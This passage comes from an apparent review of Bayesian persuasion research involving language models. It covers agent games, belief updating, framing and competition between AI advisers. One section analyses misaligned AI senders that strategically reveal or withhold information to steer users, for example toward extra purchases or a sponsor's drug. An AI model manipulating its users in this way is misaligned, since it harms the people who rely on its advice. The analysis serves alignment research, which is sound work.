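| Contribute to a project that pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Go to a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded | 192 | 125 |

More observation helped in the first two games but made no clear difference in the stag hunt, where the agents usually cooperated anyway. In these games, copying others mostly serves the group. For example, if one agent finds the better option, the others gain by following.

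In the last three games, what benefits an individual can hurt the group. In the shared-pool game, each agent has 20 tokens a round. A token put into the pool becomes five, which the ten agents share equally, so the contributor gets back only half a token. Judging by the scores, agents contributed about 13 tokens a round with no links and about 6 with every link.

To check whether agents reacted to what they saw, Ilami and Heydari compared each agent's next move with the previous moves of the agents it could see and of those it could not. In the shared-pool game, an agent raised its own contribution by about 0.4 tokens when the agents it could see had contributed one token more on average. Copying could have spread high contributions just as easily, but in this model it mainly spread low ones.

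The bar game rewards agents for making different choices, as when two firms prefer not to invest together. An agent scores 10 for going to the bar if at most six agents go, −2 if more do, and 1 for staying home. Agents who see the same past attendance can switch together, leaving the bar too full one night and too empty the next. The best pattern, with six agents at the bar every night, would have scored about 820 for the group. The group did badly even with no links, and with all 90 links it scored about the same as if everyone had always stayed home.

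In the threshold game, observation can spread low contributions, but it can also help agents coordinate to reach the threshold. The score fell to 3,057 with 40 links, rose to 3,572 with 70, and fell to its lowest level with all 90.

### Why two separate groups did worst

The researchers then fixed the number of links at 40 and changed who could see whom. This made little or no difference in the first three games. These are the scores for the other three.

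| Network | Shared pool | Threshold project | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many links | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Links mix the whole group | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Every agent has the same number of links | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Two groups with a weak connection | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

Ilami and Heydari suggest that low contributions became entrenched within each of the two groups. If contributions fall in one group, its members see mostly low contributions and lower their own. They see too little of the other group for its behaviour to reverse this. In a mixed network, an agent is more likely to see a range of behaviour.

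This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the four networks differ in several ways at once. The ranking is also uncertain, because the two-group network is clearly the worst only in the shared-pool game. In the other two games, it scores so close to the network with equal numbers of links that the difference could be due to chance.

In many models of evolution, by contrast, separate clusters protect cooperation, because cooperators in a cluster earn more than the defectors around them and successful strategies spread. Qwen's agents could not copy successful strategies in this way because the links never showed them anyone's payoffs.

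Because the agents were copies of one model with the same prompt, differences in personality or ability cannot explain the results, but the results may not apply to other models. Qwen2.5 is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might recognize that copying low contributions hurts everyone, or might exploit generous agents more. The claim that observation helps in one kind of game and hurts in the other rests on three games of each kind, with only one about crowding. The researchers had also adjusted the games in pilot runs so that information could affect the outcomes.

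### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

Neither experiment measured what the agents believed. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) comes closer, using language models as both sender and receiver. The sender argues for a claim taken from online debates and similar sources, and the receiver rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after the argument. The table gives the average rise in support over 475 cases.

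| Sender | Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

With a single message, the choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama sender against Llama 3.1 8B raised its three-round gain against that receiver from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain against Mistral 7B, which was not used in training, rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67.

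The largest gains are hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Suppose a receiver with an accurate prior reports its belief, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. No sender can change its average belief, so the sender can gain only from the rounding, which is worth at most one point. Mistral moved by more than one point, although the receivers may have used the scale in some other way. The senders announced no policy and wrote any arguments they liked, so we learn more from the experiment about persuasive writing than about commitment.

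*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested updating more directly by giving models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, in three batches. Some models received the prosecution's evidence first and others received it last. A Bayesian court would reach the same final verdict in either order, because it would have seen the same evidence.

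The models responded to evidence partly as they should. Stronger evidence changed their beliefs more, but the order of the evidence still had some effect. Larger models' beliefs agreed moderately well with a Bayesian calculation, and smaller models' agreed less well. The calculation is only a rough standard, because another language model judged how strong each piece of evidence was.

Large models could also follow other updating rules when prompted to, such as conservative updating, in which the receiver moves only part of the way from its prior to the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the firm in the investment example moves 80 percent of the way. After the government's usual advice to invest, it would believe that the project had about a 62 percent chance of being good, which is below the 64.5 percent it needs to invest. The government would have to recommend only 47 percent of bad projects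 instead of 55 percent, and the chance of investment would fall from 0.775 to about 0.73. A sender who advises a language model may therefore need to know what is in the model's prompt.

Some models also have trouble working out what the theory recommends. *Information Bargaining* (2025) instructed five models to act rationally in 62 bargaining and persuasion problems with known solutions. The answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the solutions at 0.89 and 0.85. The other three models' correlations were between 0.28 and 0.49. These results measure how well models can find an equilibrium when asked to, and the models may behave differently without that instruction.

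### What framing adds

In standard theory, wording has no effect of its own. A signal's effect depends only on how often it occurs in each state, so "invest" and "this is a wonderful opportunity" are equivalent if the sender uses them in the same way. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption. In their model, the sender first chooses a framing, such as a slogan, that is the same in every state. The framing changes the receiver's prior, perhaps for no good reason. The receiver updates that prior by Bayes' rule when the signal arrives.

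Suppose half of all projects are good, but an optimistic brochure makes the firm think that 55 percent are. The government can now recommend 67 percent of bad projects, and the chance of investment rises from 0.775 to about 0.84. The firm expects to break even, but over 200 projects it gains 55 on the good ones and loses 67 on the bad ones. Framing can therefore leave a Bayesian firm worse off than no information, which signals alone could never do.

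A tiny change in framing can have a large effect if the sender's policy is fixed. In an example based on Dütting and colleagues, 33 percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. A judge who knows the true rate thinks an incriminated defendant is 49.6 percent likely to be guilty and acquits. If framing raises the judge's prior to one third, the probability reaches 50 percent, and the judge convicts about two-thirds of all defendants. (The paper prints the prosecutor's policy with the guilty and the innocent swapped, which would make a recommendation to convict proof of guilt.)

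A prosecutor who can change the policy hardly needs the framing, because she could get 66 percent of defendants convicted without it by incriminating 49 percent of innocent defendants instead of half. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that if the sender adjusts her policy to the receiver's prior, small changes in the prior have only small effects on her best payoff, except possibly when the prior rules out a state. If the policy is fixed, finding the best framing is NP-hard, even for a sender who can induce any prior.

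A sender choosing a framing has to predict its effect. Dütting and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 what fashion-conscious buyers would believe about a clothing line after reading a slogan and a description. They compared the answers with the judgements of 55 people. GPT-5.2's estimates were close to these judgements, and Claude ranked the possibilities in the same order.

The models then rewrote the text over several rounds and raised the sender's predicted payoff. This is weak evidence that the new text would work, because it comes from one product line, the 55 people were judging what other buyers would think, and the predicted improvement relied on GPT-5.2's estimates, not actual purchases.

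The description of a game can also affect how language models play it. In pilot runs of the bar game, Ilami and Heydari found that agents tended to settle into staying home. After they set the bar's capacity at 70 percent and told agents that going was "usually the better choice", attendance fluctuated. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the effect was due to the wording.

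### Will models follow private recommendations?

To test the theory directly, researchers could use a setup similar to the fishing example. They would tell two models the harbour master's rule, send each its own instruction, and measure how often they obeyed. They could then show both instructions to each model and check whether obedience fell. No published experiment appears to have tested private, correlated recommendations on language models in this way.

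*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) comes closest to measuring obedience. It relaxes the obedience condition by letting players accept a recommendation even when they could gain a little by disobeying. Suppose the harbour master tells both boats to fish lightly 60 percent of the time instead of half. A skipper who hears "lightly" would then do slightly better by fishing heavily. If both skippers obeyed anyway, each boat would earn 5.4 on average instead of 5.25.

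Zhao and colleagues fitted this model to human play and to 201,600 decisions by six versions of GPT-5. The fitted model described the overall pattern of play between AI models better than a standard theory in which players make independent mistakes. However, the decisions were one-off choices in ordinary games, so the researchers inferred how much disobedience would explain them rather than observing AI models respond to advice. The fitted model also has a separate allowance for each player and action, which helps it match the data.

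*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests whether models can coordinate without any shared signal. Its results would be a useful baseline for a test in which models receive one.

Models do not always follow good advice. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. Across 79 games in which this agent was honest, 44 percent of the agents that expressed doubt about the warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21 percent of those that expressed none. The doubt may have been rational, because nothing committed the informed agent to telling the truth. The comparison does not prove that doubt caused the deaths, since some models may be both more doubtful and worse at the game.

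A model's actions sometimes contradict its written reasoning. In the bargaining experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 180 negotiations with least or coarse information, and in none of the 90 with full information. In one case, a buyer who valued the item at 41.4 accepted a price of 55. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model's written reasoning had recommended rejecting the offer.

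## What if the sender is a misaligned AI system?

In most of those experiments, language models were the receivers. An AI system becomes the sender when it knows something that a person doesn't and the person has to act on what it reveals. If the AI is misaligned, pursuing goals other than the user's, it can exploit this advantage as the government did with the firm. How much useful information still reaches the person?

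### Guessing a string of bits

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a simple version of this problem. The state is a string of *n* bits. The person guesses every bit and scores 1 for each correct guess. The AI sees the string and scores 1 each time the person guesses 1, right or wrong. The AI commits to a policy, and the person guesses 1 if she thinks both values are equally likely.

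Suppose an AI shopping assistant advises a person on five products, A to E, and wants her to buy as many as possible. A product's bit is 1 if the product is worth buying. Exactly two products are worth buying, and they are equally likely to be A and B, A and C, B and C, or D and E. Without advice, she buys A, B and C, which are each worth buying half the time, and skips D and E, which are each worth buying a quarter of the time. On average, she makes 3 right decisions out of 5.

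The table shows the AI's best policy over 12 rounds, with each pair worth buying in three of them.

| The AI recommends | Products worth buying | Right decisions per round |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A and B twice, A and C twice, B and C twice | 4 |
| A, B, D and E | A and B once, D and E once | 3 |
| A, C, D and E | A and C once, D and E once | 3 |
| B, C, D and E | B and C once, D and E once | 3 |

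The person now buys 3.5 products per round instead of 3, but she also makes 3.5 right decisions instead of 3. She buys D and E only if she thinks they are at least 50 percent likely to be the good pair, and then she can't be willing to buy all of A, B and C as well. The AI therefore has to reveal something useful about the others to sell her D and E.

### How much the person can gain

Yachbes and Tardos put an upper limit on the person's gain by adding the two scores. Buying a good product adds 1 to each score. Buying a bad product adds 1 to only the AI's score, skipping a bad one adds 1 to only the person's, and skipping a good one adds nothing to either. The combined score is therefore at most *n* + *P*, where *P* is the average number of 1s in the string. In the example, this is 5 + 2 = 7.

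By the usual obedience argument, the AI can get the person to guess 1 for a bit with prior *p* at most a fraction 2*p* of the time if *p* is below one half, and always otherwise. These limits sum to *M*, which is 4 in the example. If the AI reaches *M*, the person scores at most *n* + *P* − *M*, exactly what she would score from the prior alone. If the AI is fully honest, it gets only *P* and she scores *n*.

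To show that the AI can always get at least halfway from *P* to *M*, Yachbes and Tardos use a policy that works for any prior. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the person both strings without saying which is real. She thinks each is equally likely to be real, because the AI would have drawn them the other way round just as often. She therefore guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1, which happens with probability

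1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*².

For a bit with *p* = 0.4, this is 0.64. Honesty would give the AI 0.4 and the most it could get is 0.8, so it achieves more than half of the possible gain over honesty. It achieves at least half for every *p*.

The AI's best policy does at least as well as this one, so the person's score is at most halfway between her prior-only score and a perfect score. Her prior-only score is at least *n*/2, because she can guess the more likely value of each bit. The halfway point is therefore at most 3/2 of her prior-only score. For example, someone who would get 60 of 100 bits right without the AI can get at most 80 right with it.

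This result sets an upper limit on the benefit but doesn't guarantee any. The person is guaranteed only the score she would get using her prior alone, and even that requires her to understand the policy and update correctly.

She gains nothing if the bits are independent. The AI can treat each bit as a separate one-receiver problem and reach its ceiling on all of them, because she can't learn about one bit from advice about another. She gains little if the bits are nearly independent. For example, if every string is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gets at most 5 more bits right out of 100.

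Correlated bits can help her more. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which she scores 3.1 from the prior alone and 3.9 under one of the AI's best policies, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

However, she gets 3.9 only if the AI breaks a tie in her favour. Five of the six bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if the AI says nothing, she guesses 1 for all five. That gives the AI 5, the most it can get, and gives her 3.1. Yachbes and Tardos define her score using whichever of the AI's best policies is best for her. In the shopping example, all of the AI's best policies give her 3.5, so the choice between them doesn't affect her score.

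### One listener or many

A comparison with private signals follows from Yachbes and Tardos's lemmas, though they do not make it themselves. Suppose a different person guesses each bit and sees only a private signal. Each person's willingness to obey then depends only on their own bit, so the AI can reach its ceiling on every bit, for a total of *M*, under every prior, however the bits are correlated. The combined score is still at most *n* + *P*, so the people together score no more than they would using the prior alone.

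If five people each decide on one product, the AI can say nothing to the three considering A, B and C, and they will always buy. It can recommend D and E to the other two in all three rounds when these products are good and in three of the nine rounds when they are bad. The AI then makes 4 sales per round instead of 3.5, and the buyers make 3 right decisions instead of 3.5. In the six-bit example, the AI would get 5.8 instead of 5, and the people would get 3.1 instead of up to 3.9.

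A common signal can leave people a gain because it ties the guesses together. A message that sells D also tells the listener something about A, B and C, whether she is one person deciding on everything or one of five people who all see the same message. An AI that advises each person in a separate conversation does not face this constraint. (With a common signal, the AI's best policy may also be hard to compute, as it is for public persuasion in general.)

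### Competition between misaligned AIs

People can often choose between AIs. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can give a user nearly everything a perfectly aligned AI would, even if every available AI is misaligned. They assume that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, plus a constant, matches the user's payoff to within ε for every action and state.

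Their example is a doctor who consults two AIs, one sponsored by the maker of drug A and the other by the maker of drug B. Of 100 patients, 40 need drug A and 60 need drug B, but the doctor can't tell which patients need which. She gains 1 for each patient who gets the right drug. Each AI also gains 1 for each of these patients, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two AIs' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 1 per patient, so the condition holds with no error.

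If A's AI were the only one, it would recommend A to the 40 patients who need it and to 40 who don't. The doctor would get 60 prescriptions right, the same as if she gave everyone B. But suppose she can evaluate both AIs and then use whichever serves her better.

| Advice the doctor follows | Right prescriptions | Payoff to A's AI | Payoff to B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice from A's AI | 60 | 220 | 100 |
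| Honest advice from either AI | 100 | 180 | 220 |

B's AI gains by offering honest advice, and the doctor switches to it. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Replacing bad advice with honest advice raises the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, so at least one AI gains from the change. An outcome in which the user does badly therefore can't be an equilibrium. If the match is off by up to ε, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, because the error can apply to both the equilibrium outcome and the honest one.

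The same guarantee holds if the user consults all the AIs before each decision, provided that one honest AI could teach her the best action. But the AIs must have different biases. If A's manufacturer sponsored both AIs, each would prefer 220 to 180, and neither would give honest advice.

The AIs must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge advised by a prosecution AI and a defence AI, whose payoffs add up to the judge's. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each AI acts as though it were the only adviser, the prosecution AI says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence AI recommends acquitting every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, the same as if she convicted everyone.

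### Does the condition hold in practice?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on several datasets. For film ratings, they compared average human ratings with those of 100 versions of a language model, each given a differently worded prompt. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error more than 70 percent below the best single version's. On opinion polls, combinations of up to nine models also matched individual people better than the best single model did. These tests measure average error, while the theorem's condition concerns the largest error over all actions and states. The models also were not competing for users, so the tests show only that suitable combinations exist.

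The condition could also arise by chance. If developers all aim for the user's goals but miss in random directions, their errors tend to cancel out. With ten actions and ten states, the bound that Collina and colleagues prove implies that about 1,660 AIs are enough to keep the error at or below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 percent probability. Fewer may be enough, since the bound is conservative and assumes that every AI has equal weight. But it also assumes independent errors. Errors that all the AIs share, perhaps because they learned from similar data, would not cancel out.

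The guarantee also depends on commitment, which is a reasonable assumption for an AI with fixed weights that remembers little between conversations. Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk may be a better model for AIs that change over time. The guarantee also requires the user to know how each AI behaves, interpret its answers by Bayes' rule and act optimally. A weaker version of the result allows her to choose somewhat randomly, but she must still form correct beliefs.

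### Many users

Private signals from a single sender can remove everything people would otherwise gain, but when several AIs compete, users can benefit if each AI can treat them differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if AIs can personalise their behaviour, a similar condition protects every user in every equilibrium. If each AI has to behave the same way towards everyone, users may learn almost nothing under the same condition.

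In an example based on theirs, two users, Hal and Ida, each need an answer that both AIs know. A user who isn't told the answer gives up, since that is slightly better than guessing. The first AI gains 1 if Hal gets the answer and 2 if Ida gives up. The second gains 1 if Ida gets the answer and 2 if Hal gives up. If the AIs must treat both users alike, it is an equilibrium for both to stay silent, because each then gains 2 and would gain only 1 by revealing the answer.

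With personalisation, the first AI can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by telling only Hal. The second AI has the same reason to tell Ida. Both users then get the answer, and each AI ends up with 1, less than if both had stayed silent.

### Why several senders are hard to analyse

Competition doesn't always produce more information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies, each of which can reveal only whether its own drug works for a given customer. Each drug works for 20 percent of customers. Half of all customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50 percent likely to work. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 percent of customers. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent. If only one reveals, it sells to 20 percent and its silent rival sells to 40 percent. Both therefore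 stay silent, although they would reveal everything if they could act together.

The result would change if each company could also test the other's drug, because each would want to expose its rival's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can produce any more informative outcome on its own, whatever the others do. AIs with different data may not meet this condition. When AIs have different information, the guarantee for personalised AIs covers only what any of the relevant AIs could have told the user.

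Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, show that even when senders share the same information, adding a sender can reduce the information revealed if senders can't correlate their signals freely, if they move in turn, or if they choose their policies at random. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman also find that senders who move in turn never produce a more informative equilibrium than senders who move simultaneously.

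AIs may also never reach the equilibrium that a theorem describes, because finding an equilibrium is hard in general. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that it is NP-hard for a sender to find its best response even to one other sender. Each message from the other sender gives the receiver a different belief, so the responding sender has to design one policy that works for many beliefs, much as in public persuasion.

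There may also be several equilibria. If at least two senders reveal everything, no sender can change what the receiver learns, so full revelation is an equilibrium. But Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to find other outcomes that were better for the senders and that no sender could improve on with a small change. When its condition on payoffs holds, the guarantee in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* avoids this problem because it covers every equilibrium.

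*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reaches a more favourable conclusion under different assumptions. It finds that a receiver who deals with only one sender of his choice gets the whole benefit of the information if the senders are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences.

Senders may also compete to be chosen, as AI agents might compete for a task. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that similar senders reveal more about their quality as their number grows, but reveal it fully only in the limit. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, prove that when the senders' qualities are independent, full information is worth at most 22.19 times as much to the receiver as what she gets in equilibrium. In the worst case, it is worth at least twice as much. No such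 upper bound exists if a bad choice can harm her.

The receiver may do better by making a commitment of her own. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) study a buyer who chooses between sellers who each know only their own product's quality. If she buys whichever product looks best, honesty is an equilibrium only for some priors. If she instead commits in advance to a possibly random rule for responding to what she learns, she can make honesty an equilibrium for any prior and still get the highest payoff possible.
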